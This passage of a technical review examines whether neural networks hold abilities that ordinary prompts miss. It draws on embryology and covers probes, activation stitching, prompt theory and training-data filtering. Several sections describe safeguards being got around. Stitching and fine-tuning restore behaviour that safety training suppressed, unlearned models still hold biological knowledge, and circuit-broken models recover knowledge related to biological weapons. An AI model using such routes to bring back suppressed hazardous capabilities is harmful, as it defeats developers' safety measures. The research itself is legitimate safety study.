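Other researchers have borrowed from embryology to describe training itself. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from Waddington's 1957 image of a developing cell descending through a landscape towards its final form. Cells of one type differ in detail but pass through the same stages, and the researchers asked whether neural networks do too.

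They tracked the local learning coefficient, which is low when many small changes to the weights leave the model's error unchanged, and higher when the data constrain the weights more tightly. Pauses in its rise or fall marked the boundaries between stages. The later version of the study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describes five stages in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, and then common short phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth.

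The second stage is the most relevant to competence. In this stage, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism began to use the same part of the internal state, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. The groundwork for an ability can therefore exist before the ability is detectable in behaviour, although a model with only the groundwork does not yet have a working ability that better prompts could elicit.

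Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same small model with a method from cell biology. Biologists often measure the activity of many genes in each cell and plot the results as a map, with similar cells close together. Wang and colleagues mapped short pieces of text instead of cells, and replaced gene activity with sixteen numbers, one for each attention head. Each number estimates how changes to that head's weights would affect the prediction of one token in relation to the model's overall error.

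The resulting map was long and thin early in training. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, it thickened as tokens that complete a repeated pattern moved away from the others, which is how the induction mechanism appears in this kind of plot. The map also showed a group of space characters, ordered by the number of preceding spaces, that the researchers had not known to look for. Three more training runs produced similar maps, although different heads performed the computations in each.

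Hoogland et al. and Wang et al. recorded when structure formed, but neither study tried to elicit an ability that the model had failed to show. They also used a very small model without MLP blocks, and Wang et al. say it is an open question whether their maps would reveal structure in larger models.

### Where the comparison strains

A receptor is a particular molecule whose gene biologists can delete, whereas researchers call a head an induction head if it passes a threshold on a test, and other parts of the model may do the same work. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with eight heads in its second layer to label images from examples. Accuracy stayed at around 98% when they removed the strongest head, and also when they kept that head and removed the other seven. They warn that removal experiments alone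 can lead researchers to dismiss a part that does perform the function.

Attention heads may not be the main place to look. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in small models, removing the MLP block in the strongest induction head's layer harmed copying from the prompt at least as much as removing the head itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component. They copied better than standard models but had only 4 induction heads on one test, compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models. An evaluator who measured copying ability by counting induction heads would wrongly rank the standard models higher.

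Removing a part can also change the response without eliminating it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole concepts. Without the token-copying heads, models tend to paraphrase text they would otherwise repeat exactly. The steps are hard to separate too. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies heads that continue a pattern of abstract symbols, and suggests that their outputs are function vectors. If that is right, the part that carries the signal also performs some of the operation.

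Cells also have shared and overlapping parts, such as the FGF cascade, so the difference is one of degree. But because of that difference, removing one part of a model usually supports a weaker conclusion than deleting a well-understood gene in a mouse.

A larger difference is that a prompt can carry content. FGF contains no part of a lens protein, so the cell has to make the protein from its own genes. Some prompts work similarly, such as the one that leads to "Cairo". But in another task that Şahin and colleagues describe, the model has to return the first word of a list, so it can copy the answer from the prompt. A document in the prompt can also contain a fact that the weights lack. This is closer to supplying frog tissue with the Brachyury protein than to treating it with activin. The model doesn't need to have stored the fact, but it still needs the structure to find and use it.

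Repeated trials also differ between embryos and language models. Waddington's pieces of newt ectoderm may have differed in competence, and he could not return one to its earlier state and test it again. An evaluator can give the same model the same prompt a thousand times, so a 40% success rate describes one model's response to one prompt. A transformer also normally gives every possible token some probability. A complete absence of response is therefore rare, and whether the model counts as able to respond depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

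The analogy fits training least well, because training changes the model itself. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but fine-tuning may add a missing part while the evaluator is testing whether the model already had it. Researchers have to compare the model's internal mechanisms before and after fine-tuning to tell whether the part was added.

Training can also take an ability away. Kapl and colleagues trained models on sequences of eight labelled images followed by one more image to label. When each kind of image kept the same label throughout training, a model could either use the examples or memorise the labels. Its ability to learn new labels from examples rose early, then gradually declined as memorisation improved. The decline resembles the end of a period of competence, but it depended on the training data. When the labels changed with every sequence, which made memorising them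 useless, the models reached almost 100% accuracy.

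## Can a model have an ability that ordinary prompts do not reach?

To show that a model has a latent capability, researchers need a way to get the right answer other than an ordinary prompt. They can read the answer from the model's internal state, but the model may never use that information. They can also change the internal state and see whether the output improves, but the improvement may come from the intervention rather than the model. Some experiments answer these objections much better than others.

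### Drawing a small blue circle

The clearest controlled case comes from image models. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. Each model received a few numbers specifying a circle's colour and size instead of a written prompt. It trained on large red, large blue and small red circles, and was then asked to draw a small blue one. No training picture showed that combination, so the model could succeed only if it had learned to vary colour and size separately. A separate classifier judged the pictures.

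The researchers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and tried three ways of getting each one to produce a small blue circle. Plain prompting used the same range of numbers for "small" and "blue" as the training data. Exaggerated conditioning asked for a stronger blue. For example, if the training data described blue as 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue, the researchers went as far as 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95. The third method changed the model's internal representation of the request by adding to the component for blue and subtracting from the component for large.

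Early in training, none of these methods worked, and the pictures resembled one of the combinations the model had already seen. At about 6,000 steps, exaggerated conditioning and the internal changes both began to produce small blue circles in all five training runs. With plain prompting, some runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and the others did not. An evaluator who used only plain prompts at step 7,000 would have concluded that the model could not draw a small blue circle.

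The timing is good evidence that the interventions did not create the ability they seemed to reveal, because the same changes did not work before about step 6,000. Exaggerated conditioning also acts only through the model's normal input, although with values outside the training range. Park and colleagues tried five strengths of blue and reported the best result, which gives this intervention a slight advantage over a single plain prompt. But that advantage can't explain why every run changed at about the same step.

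In a second experiment, on colour and shape, the researchers hid the word "red" in half of the training prompts for red triangles, so that the model would tend to associate triangles with red. They then asked for a blue triangle. With exaggerated conditioning, the models reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps. With plain prompting, three of the five runs were still failing after 2,000 steps.

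### Swapping the embedding module

These results show that the model had the ability before plain prompts could elicit it, but not which part of the model kept those prompts from working. The cause could be the embedding module, which converts the requested colour and size into an internal representation, or the larger network that uses that representation to draw the picture. Park and colleagues put the embedding module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, left the drawing network unchanged, and gave the combined model the plain prompt.

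In some of the five runs, the earlier drawing network drew small blue circles from about the same step at which exaggerated conditioning had begun to work. Only the embedding module had changed, so the drawing network must already have been able to produce the picture but had lacked a usable representation of the request.

The swap did not work in the other runs. If the finished model still fails on plain prompts, its embedding module is a poor one to swap in, and we can learn little about the earlier drawing network from a failed swap. Park and colleagues conclude only that the two parts might take on separate roles in some runs. So the last stage of learning does not always consist of connecting the input to a finished ability.

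The swap follows the same logic as the experiment that paired normal tissue with tissue lacking Pax6. It is cleaner in one respect, because no stray cells can travel with the donor part. But the donor module has had thousands more training steps than the network it joins, so it may do some work that the drawing network would have done with an earlier embedding module. In a model this simple, that work must be small, because the module only passes on a list of numbers and does none of the drawing.

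How far the result applies to language models is less clear. Park and colleagues knew exactly which ability to look for and which numbers to exaggerate. A written prompt has no such number for "more careful" or "better at proofs", and many language tasks need a long sequence of operations, any of which the model could lack. The gap in the circle experiment also often closed with more training, whereas an evaluator usually has a finished model.

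An experiment with photographs of faces suggests that the gap between having an ability and reaching it by prompting can last. The models were trained on men with and without hats and on women without hats, then tested on producing women with hats. Plain prompting never succeeded in 2 million training steps, but changing the models' internals began to work at around 500,000. These were image models with two adjustable features, so the result shows that a hidden ability is possible, not that it is common in language models.

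### Facts that a model can rank but does not state

A hidden ability in a language model might be a fact that its weights store but the model does not produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Researchers sometimes train models to hide an ability so they can test elicitation methods, but nobody had done so with these three. The test had about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and used another language model to mark them. If no sample was correct, they added the correct answer.

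They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculating how often the correct one scored higher:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs.

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. The researchers trained it on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

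The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts, so pass@1000 would count these questions as failures. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

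One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, almost none. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "BMW" near the bottom, so its K was perfect, but it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct. A probe can therefore get a perfect K by ranking the right answer above the alternatives, even if it rates that answer as more likely wrong than right.

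The model also had help in this test that it would not have in use, because someone else supplied the correct answer for the probe to rank. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% only when they manually added correct answers missing from the samples, which requires already knowing those answers.

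### Information that a model contains but may not use

The objection is strongest against probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, points out that an internal state can contain information left over from earlier processing that nothing later uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain tokens in the final layer, but replacing those tokens' internal states did not change the model's answer. Replacing tokens in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there, so probes can also miss states that affect the answer.

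A probe's success where a model fails does not settle whether the model has an ability that ordinary prompts do not reach. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe identified the correct value in 73.9% of the trials that a model got wrong, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The paper describes this information as present but not used. Better prompting will not help if nothing in the model can use the information.

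A probe's score also needs a baseline. According to *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), probes can recover information about a word's spelling from its own tokens, largely from their embeddings before the first layer. That information is present whether or not the prompt asks about spelling. Asking about spelling adds a separate signal at the position where the answer will appear, and only this signal is stronger in larger models. Researchers who do not separate the two could mistake a fixed property of the input for something the model has computed.

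Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, made the comparison most damaging to claims of hidden knowledge. They asked a model with 600 million weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe would score the valid one higher about 96% of the time.

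The model's own output scores contained most of this knowledge, so a probe was not the only way to reach it. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for "NO" from the score for "YES" and found that the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, with a ranking success of 89%. But "YES" scored higher than "NO" in every case. When they required a larger lead before counting an answer as "YES", accuracy rose to 81%. They set this threshold on some logical structures and tested it on others.

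Four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%, mainly by correcting the same bias. So the model had an ability that the original prompt did not bring out, and an evaluator could reach it without a probe. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's ranking was less than one percentage point better than the output scores' ranking.

Villuri and colleagues used this comparison to diagnose why a model's answers are no better than chance. If its output scores rank the answers well, the problem is a badly placed threshold, which better prompts or a simple correction may fix. If only the probe ranks them well, the information is in the model but does not reach its output. If neither ranks them well, the probe has found no hidden answer, though a more complex method might.

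Another task required the model to track an ant's position on a grid. With four to six moves, the output scores and the probe both ranked answers only slightly better than chance (54% and 58%). With two or three moves, the figures were 59% and 70%, so the probe found some information that the output scores did not reflect. The method can therefore find concealed information, but not in every case.

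Another of their results is a reason for caution about probes of written answers. When models had to write their own conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the internal state did. These models' wrong answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot without looking inside the model.

A badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the result from Gekhman and colleagues, because they compared rankings, and adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. They also tested the model's own true-or-false judgements, which did better than its probability of producing the answer but worse than the probe. Their experiment is good evidence that the information is present, but the objection still applies because they didn't test whether the model can use what the probe detects when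 it writes an answer.

### A test that uses only the model's answers

Researchers can avoid the problem by making the model state the fact itself. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 language models. They gave each model the text that leads up to a fact, but not the fact, and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. If it was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as encoded.

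A fact counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two asked in the original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately.

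The difference between encoding and recall is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from Wikipedia's less popular pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. For popular pages, it had encoded 99.5% of the facts and could directly recall 84.6% of those. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but generally not when they could choose it from a list.

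Part of the overall gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four, so a model that was equally erratic on every test would also show a gap. The effect of reasoning is stronger evidence that models encode facts they do not directly recall. When models designed to reason could do so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5–20% of those they had not encoded. Part of this difference may arise because encoded facts are easier to work out from other knowledge, but the questions did not require several steps of inference.

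The objection largely does not apply to this experiment, because the model produced the fact itself in response to ordinary text that did not contain it. The passage may sometimes have made the answer easier to guess, although the researchers excluded facts that seemed guessable. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems reachable only with a probe may often be reachable with the right context. They did not test this on the questions that Gekhman and colleagues used, so it remains a possible explanation of the earlier result.

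### Passing stored states between two models

Two papers from autumn 2026 go further than probes by moving internal states between a model and its fine-tuned version. Both test whether one model can act on what the other has computed.

When a transformer writes a token, attention reads two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The model stores them in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models with up to 8 billion weights on 12 tasks and exchanged caches between each fine-tuned model and its original. They swapped the cache across all layers, either for the prompt alone or for the prompt and the answer so far. One model summarises most earlier text in a different form, and for that model they also swapped the summary.

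After fine-tuning on German answers, the model Qwen2.5 replied in German to English questions. The original model normally replied in English, but when given the fine-tuned model's cache for all but the last token of the prompt, it answered in German in 78–97% of responses, across settings that varied how strongly each training step changed the weights. Other habits of style and format also transferred to the original models, although a habit of writing only in lower case reached just 48% in Qwen2.5.

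Harmful tendencies also transferred through the cache. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave seriously misaligned answers to 7.2% of test questions, while the original model gave none. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt and the answer so far, its rate rose to 4.8%.

Fine-tuning had also taught the models to extract records from text, turn requests into a formal structure, and convert Georgian and Hungarian spelling into pronunciation. But the fine-tuned models' cache gave the original models almost none of these abilities, except for some of the pronunciation. When fine-tuned models received the original's cache for the prompt, they lost most of their new habits but generally kept these abilities. When the swap also covered the answer so far, they became much worse at extracting records and producing the formal structure.

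For German, the original model wrote the answers with its own weights, so it must already have had the language ability it needed. Loos and Eberle also report that an explicit instruction can produce similar performance on every style and format habit they tested, which independently answers the objection. The cache acted like an inducer, supplying a signal that the plain English questions had not, and the original model already had the structure needed to respond to it.

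The failures are harder to interpret because the original models may have lacked the task abilities, or this kind of fine-tuning may not have put the necessary signal in the cache. Loos and Eberle note that a cache other researchers trained specifically for reasoning tasks matched the accuracy of fine-tuning. The result also depends on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). At the usual rate, none of the fine-tuned model's answers stayed German with the original model's cache, but at a rate twenty times higher, 86% did.

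### Replacing the state at one layer

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, instead replaced the model's whole internal state at one layer. They gave the same prompt to a donor and a receiver, inserted the donor's state into the receiver at the chosen layer, and let the receiver's remaining layers finish the calculation. They repeated this for every token, including each new token in the answer. This is equivalent to running the donor's early layers followed by the receiver's late ones, so they call it activation stitching.

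In the main experiments, the donor was the original model and the receiver was its fine-tuned version. One receiver, a 14-billion-weight model trained on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers to 35.6% of general questions. Stitching at layer 19 reduced this to 13.5%, and at layer 20 to 5.0%, even though more than half of the fine-tuned layers still ran afterwards. Its medical advice improved less, scoring 58.3 out of 100 with stitching at layer 20, compared with 81.9 for the original model. In other pairs, stitching often brought back earlier behaviour, including behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

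In a smaller model trained on the same kind of advice, stitching at layer 10 reduced misaligned answers from 35% to 4%, whereas random noise of equal strength left the rate between 23% and 39%, and states from unrelated text produced no coherent answers. The fine-tuned layers could therefore still use the original model's state for that particular prompt.

Sharma and Trivedi also reversed the pairing, taking the early layers from the fine-tuned model and the late layers from the original. The misalignment then appeared only when most of the layers were fine-tuned. Removing the misalignment from the fine-tuned model required replacing fewer layers than installing it in the original.

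But a receiver can give a correct answer because the donor has already worked it out. Sharma and Trivedi tested this on models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" biological knowledge. One answered about 31% of four-option questions correctly, and stitching in the original model's state at layer 6 raised this to 63%. They then reordered the options in the donor's copy of each question. The stitched model chose the letter correct for the donor's version 61% of the time and the letter correct for its own version only 13% of the time. Its apparent recovery came from the donor's answer, so the original stitching result does not show that the unlearned model had kept the knowledge.

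In a further experiment without a donor, Sharma and Trivedi compared the unlearned model's average internal state on the biology questions with its average state on general questions, and removed that difference at one layer. Accuracy on new biology questions rose from 31% to 49%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. In a second unlearned model, accuracy rose from 24% to 39%. Because they made the same adjustment for every question, it could not have supplied the individual answers, so the unlearned models must still have held part of the knowledge.

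## What can a prompt, a document or a tool add to a model?

A new prompt can improve a model's score by indicating which of the model's existing abilities to use, or by supplying something the weights lack, such as a fact. Theories of prompting mostly concern the choice among existing abilities. Documents and tools can also supply what is missing.

### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained network as a predictor that has to work out which task it is facing. During training, it receives sequences from many tasks, and nothing labels the task behind each one. To predict the next token well, it has to infer the task from the tokens so far. If the network is flexible enough and training goes well, its predictions approach those of an ideal Bayesian predictor:

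P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | task, text so far) × P(task | text so far),

where the sum runs over all the training tasks. Before any text arrives, the probability of a task is its prior, which is how often the task occurred in training. Each new token then raises the probability of the tasks that make it likely and lowers the probability of the others. A prompt is extra text at the start, so it changes how much weight each task gets but can't add a task to the list.

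In theory, some prompt can therefore make a model perform any single task with a prior above zero, because enough suitable text will make that task almost certain. But no amount of text can raise a prior of zero. If the target also requires behaviour unlike that of any training task, prompting may not produce it, and developers may have to change the weights. Prompting also can't produce some mixtures of tasks, even when training covered every task in the mixture.

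Genewein and colleagues use the example of a network trained on coin flips. Each training sequence comes from one coin, whose chance of heads (its bias) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The ideal predictor then follows Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. Suppose the target task is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prefix of eight flips with one head, the rule gives (1 + 1)/(8 + 2), which is exactly 0.2.

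That prediction is right for the next flip, but the predictor is still uncertain about the coin's bias. Ten heads in a row would raise its prediction to 12/20, or 0.6, whereas someone who knew the bias would still predict 0.2. A longer prefix makes the prediction more stable. After 998 flips with 199 heads, the prediction is also 0.2, but ten more heads would raise it only to about 0.21.

Genewein and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. They tried every prefix of six flips, and none gave the best possible performance on the 0.2 coin. Laplace's rule helps explain why, since a prefix of six flips can give a prediction of 1/8 or 1/4, but not 1/5.

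A soft prompt of the same length did reach the best possible performance in both networks. A soft prompt replaces input tokens with lists of numbers, which the researchers train while leaving the network's weights unchanged. These lists usually don't match any real token, so they can put the network into states that no sequence of flips would produce.

### A coin that could be either of two

Now suppose the coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with each equally likely. After ten heads, the odds in favour of 0.8 are 4^10, or about a million to one, so the right prediction for heads on the next toss is about 0.80. The unprompted predictor gives 11/12, or about 0.92, because it still allows for coins that land heads 95% or 99% of the time.

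No prefix of real flips can fix this. The predictor starts with every bias equally likely, so after h heads in n flips, the probability density of a bias θ is proportional to

θ^h × (1 − θ)^(n − h).

This curve has a single peak, at h/n. The predictor would need a curve with two peaks to allow for 0.2 and 0.8 but nothing in between. Each head multiplies the curve by θ and each tail by 1 − θ. The logarithms of both factors are concave, meaning that they never bend upwards. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and a sum of concave curves is also concave. More flips can therefore move or narrow the peak, but they can't split it in two.

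For example, a balanced prefix of five heads and five tails puts the peak at 0.5, a bias that the target rules out. After ten more heads, the prediction is 16/22, or about 0.73, which is too low, whereas it was too high without the prefix.

In the experiments, no prefix of real flips and no soft prompt reached the best possible performance on the two-coin task, even when the soft prompts had 25 items instead of six. The mathematical argument covers only real flips, so it left open whether a soft prompt could succeed. Full fine-tuning reached the best possible performance in both networks.

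However, the limit depends on the training tasks. If the predictor had trained on only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prefix would leave both equally likely. Genewein and colleagues also describe a predictor trained on sequences of many separate runs, each of which can use a new coin. A prompt with enough such runs could indicate that the coins come in two kinds.

In theory, an idealised predictor covering every computable pattern could be prompted to approximate any one of them, although the prompt might have to be extremely long. Large language models train on such varied text that it's hard to say which tasks or mixtures of tasks are new to them.

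### The best prompt depends on the model

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) found that a sample of the target task is often not the best prompt. Suppose a predictor has trained on two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.7, and the prompt should make it predict flips of the 0.7 coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Ten typical flips of the coin, with seven heads and three tails, bring the odds to about 340 to 1, while just five heads in a row bring them to about 525 to 1.

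The best prompt for this predictor is therefore all heads, even though a 0.7 coin would usually produce some tails in five flips. But the same five heads would lead the predictor trained on every possible bias to overestimate the probability of heads as 6/7, or about 0.86. An evaluator who knows only the target task can't tell which prompt will work best, because that also depends on what the model has already learned.

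Wenliang and colleagues found that, in a game of choosing between two slot machines, demonstrations by an expert player steered the predictor less effectively than the best prompts did. They also found that searching for the best prompt on a limited sample of the task gave inconsistent results, and that a larger sample did not always help. A prompt that performs well on one model may therefore be a poor test of another, even if both have learned the target task.

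### What a prefix can change inside a transformer

The Bayesian account describes a network by its predictions, whereas Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, examined what happens inside an attention head. They studied prefix-tuning, which trains extra lists of numbers for every layer rather than only for the input. Every text prompt or soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't.

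Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, 60% to one and 40% to the other. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the words get 30% and 20%, so the ratio between them is still 3 to 2. In general, if the prefix takes a share λ, then

new output = λ × (prefix content) + (1 − λ) × (old output).

A prefix can push an attention head's output in a fixed direction, but it can't change which of two words the head attends to more. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that determine where the head attends.

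Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers trained to process lists of numbers. One model had learned only to sort in ascending order. Others had learned four skills: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two to each number.

| Skills learned before | New target | Accuracy after prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 0% |
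| All four skills | Any one of the four | 90–98% |
| All four skills | Ascending sort, then add one | 93% |
| All four skills | Replace each number with how often it occurs | 1% |

Full fine-tuning taught the first model to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, so the task was not too hard. Before prefix-tuning, the model with four skills got each task right only about a quarter of the time, because its input didn't indicate which task to do. The prefix supplied that information, much as an inducer determines which path Waddington's competent tissue takes.

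The model had never sorted and then added one in training, so its result on that task shows that a prompt can produce new behaviour if the model already has the skill for each operation the task requires. Counting how often each number occurs needs operations that the four skills did not provide.

Petrov and colleagues also tested whether the prefix had failed at counting because it contained too few adjustable numbers. They compared it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, using exactly as many adjustable numbers for each. LoRA reached 92% accuracy, while the prefix reached 0%. The difference therefore came from where the changes could act, not from the number of adjustable numbers.

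The result about attention is exact only within a single layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a prefix in a lower layer changes the input to higher layers, which can change where they attend. Petrov and colleagues had already described this effect but argued that it still gives a prefix less control than fine-tuning. Their descending-sort experiment used a single-layer model, where the limit applies most directly.

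*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) raises a stronger objection. It reports that prefixes substantially changed attention patterns in language models, and longer prefixes changed them more, yet the models still performed badly. If so, fixed attention may not be the main reason that prefix-tuning fails in large models. The sorting experiments are still good evidence that a prompt can select and combine skills more easily than it can add them, but they don't establish what a prompt can and can't add to a large language model.

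### Inputs that supply the ability themselves

Other theoretical results seem to contradict this limit. Petrov and colleagues later proved that some transformers can approximate any function from one sequence to another if they receive the right prefix. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), such a model needs only one attention head, but its number of layers must grow in proportion to the sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes an eight-layer transformer, with a specially designed first layer, that can approximate continuous functions from short prompts.

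These proofs show that someone could build a transformer that can compute any function when given the right prefix. Not every transformer can do this, and the model that could only sort in ascending order is a counterexample. The specially built transformers can follow any prefix because their weights already contain the structure needed to read it.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed even that requirement. They proved that a transformer with one attention layer and random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions if it receives a suitable soft prompt. Each item in the prompt represents one point x_i where the function's value y_i is already known. When a new input x arrives, attention produces approximately

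f(x) ≈ Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = exp(−|x − x_i|² / 2h²).

This is a weighted average of the known values in which nearby points count most, and h sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. The averaging is built into the network's attention, and everything specific to the function is in the prompt. More points give a better approximation, but the number needed can grow quickly. For inputs that vary in ten independent ways, Hsu and Lai's error bound implies that halving the error takes about 64 times as many points, even for the smoothest functions they consider.

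Genewein and colleagues obtained a similar result in practice. They trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, which had never learned anything about coins. With the right soft prompt, its predictions were close to the best possible on both the two-coin task and the task with coins of any bias. They deteriorated quickly after 50 flips, the length of the sequences used to train the prompt, but those of the pretrained networks with a soft prompt for the 0.2 coin were only slightly worse by 200 flips.

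A soft prompt that produces good performance may therefore contain much of the ability it seems to reveal. The soft prompt for the untrained transformer had 768 adjustable numbers, and the researchers trained it on 256,000 sequences of coin flips. The network still mattered, because soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. But the transformer's weights were random, so it had no hidden ability to predict coin flips from earlier training.

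One way to check whether a trained prompt supplies an ability itself is to train the same kind of prompt on an untrained copy of the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) did this with GPT-2, an early language model, on text-labeling tasks. The untrained copy did barely better than always choosing the most common label, so the prompt had supplied little beyond that. When the trained model does much better than its untrained copy, that is good reason to credit what the model learned in training.

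### The limits of ordinary text

Most people who use a language model can't enter a soft prompt and have to write text. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved several limits on prompts made of ordinary tokens. One is that some long answers have no short prompt that reliably produces them, because there are far fewer short prompts than long answers. More generally, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers by changing only a text prompt of practical length.

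A prompt can be too short or too long to work well. If it is much shorter than the answer, it has almost no effect on the model's average error per token. A prompt much longer than the question and answer can leave the question with little influence, so the model tends to give the same answer to different questions that have the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues show that for some transformers, a prompt whose length is proportional to that of the answer avoids both problems.

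These results apply as texts become very long, so they do not rule out large effects from short prompts in everyday use. A small average effect can also change the outcome. For example, a request to show working may mainly affect the first few words of the answer, but the model then writes out intermediate steps that help it produce the rest.

Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case efficiently. Even deciding whether a good enough prompt exists for a single question and answer can be this hard. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no prompt would work, especially if the evaluator tried only prompts that resemble the task.

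### Supplying missing facts in a document

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use facts in a document without having learned them in training. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed text related to biological weapons from some of the training data.

Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter made the same cuts in the main phase. In the final phase, a small language model checked the suspect documents and the filter removed only those that seemed relevant, which were 4.96% of the documents in that phase.

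O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to such weapons but not dangerous in itself. Choosing the longest of the four options gave the right answer to 46% of the original questions, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never showed the model the list of options and instead measured the probability the model assigned to each option separately. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

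O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred. They acknowledge, however, that 10,000 steps is not much training for someone with enough suitable text.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which leaves the training data unchanged and later trains the model to scramble its internal state when it processes harmful text. The two methods gave broadly similar results on the ordinary questions. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly recovered the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve. The unrelated text couldn't have taught the missing biology, so the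 circuit-broken models must still have held much of it.

The models differed most clearly when they were given a document. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models and a model trained on unfiltered data answered well. The circuit-broken models still did badly, although the abstract contained the answer.

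The filtered models lacked the facts but kept the ability to read them from a document. In this respect, they resemble the mouse eye tissue without BMP-4, where adding the missing protein allowed lens induction. Circuit breaking interfered with the response itself, so supplying the facts was not enough. But fine-tuning the circuit-broken models on the relevant text and then giving them the abstract overcame the safeguard.

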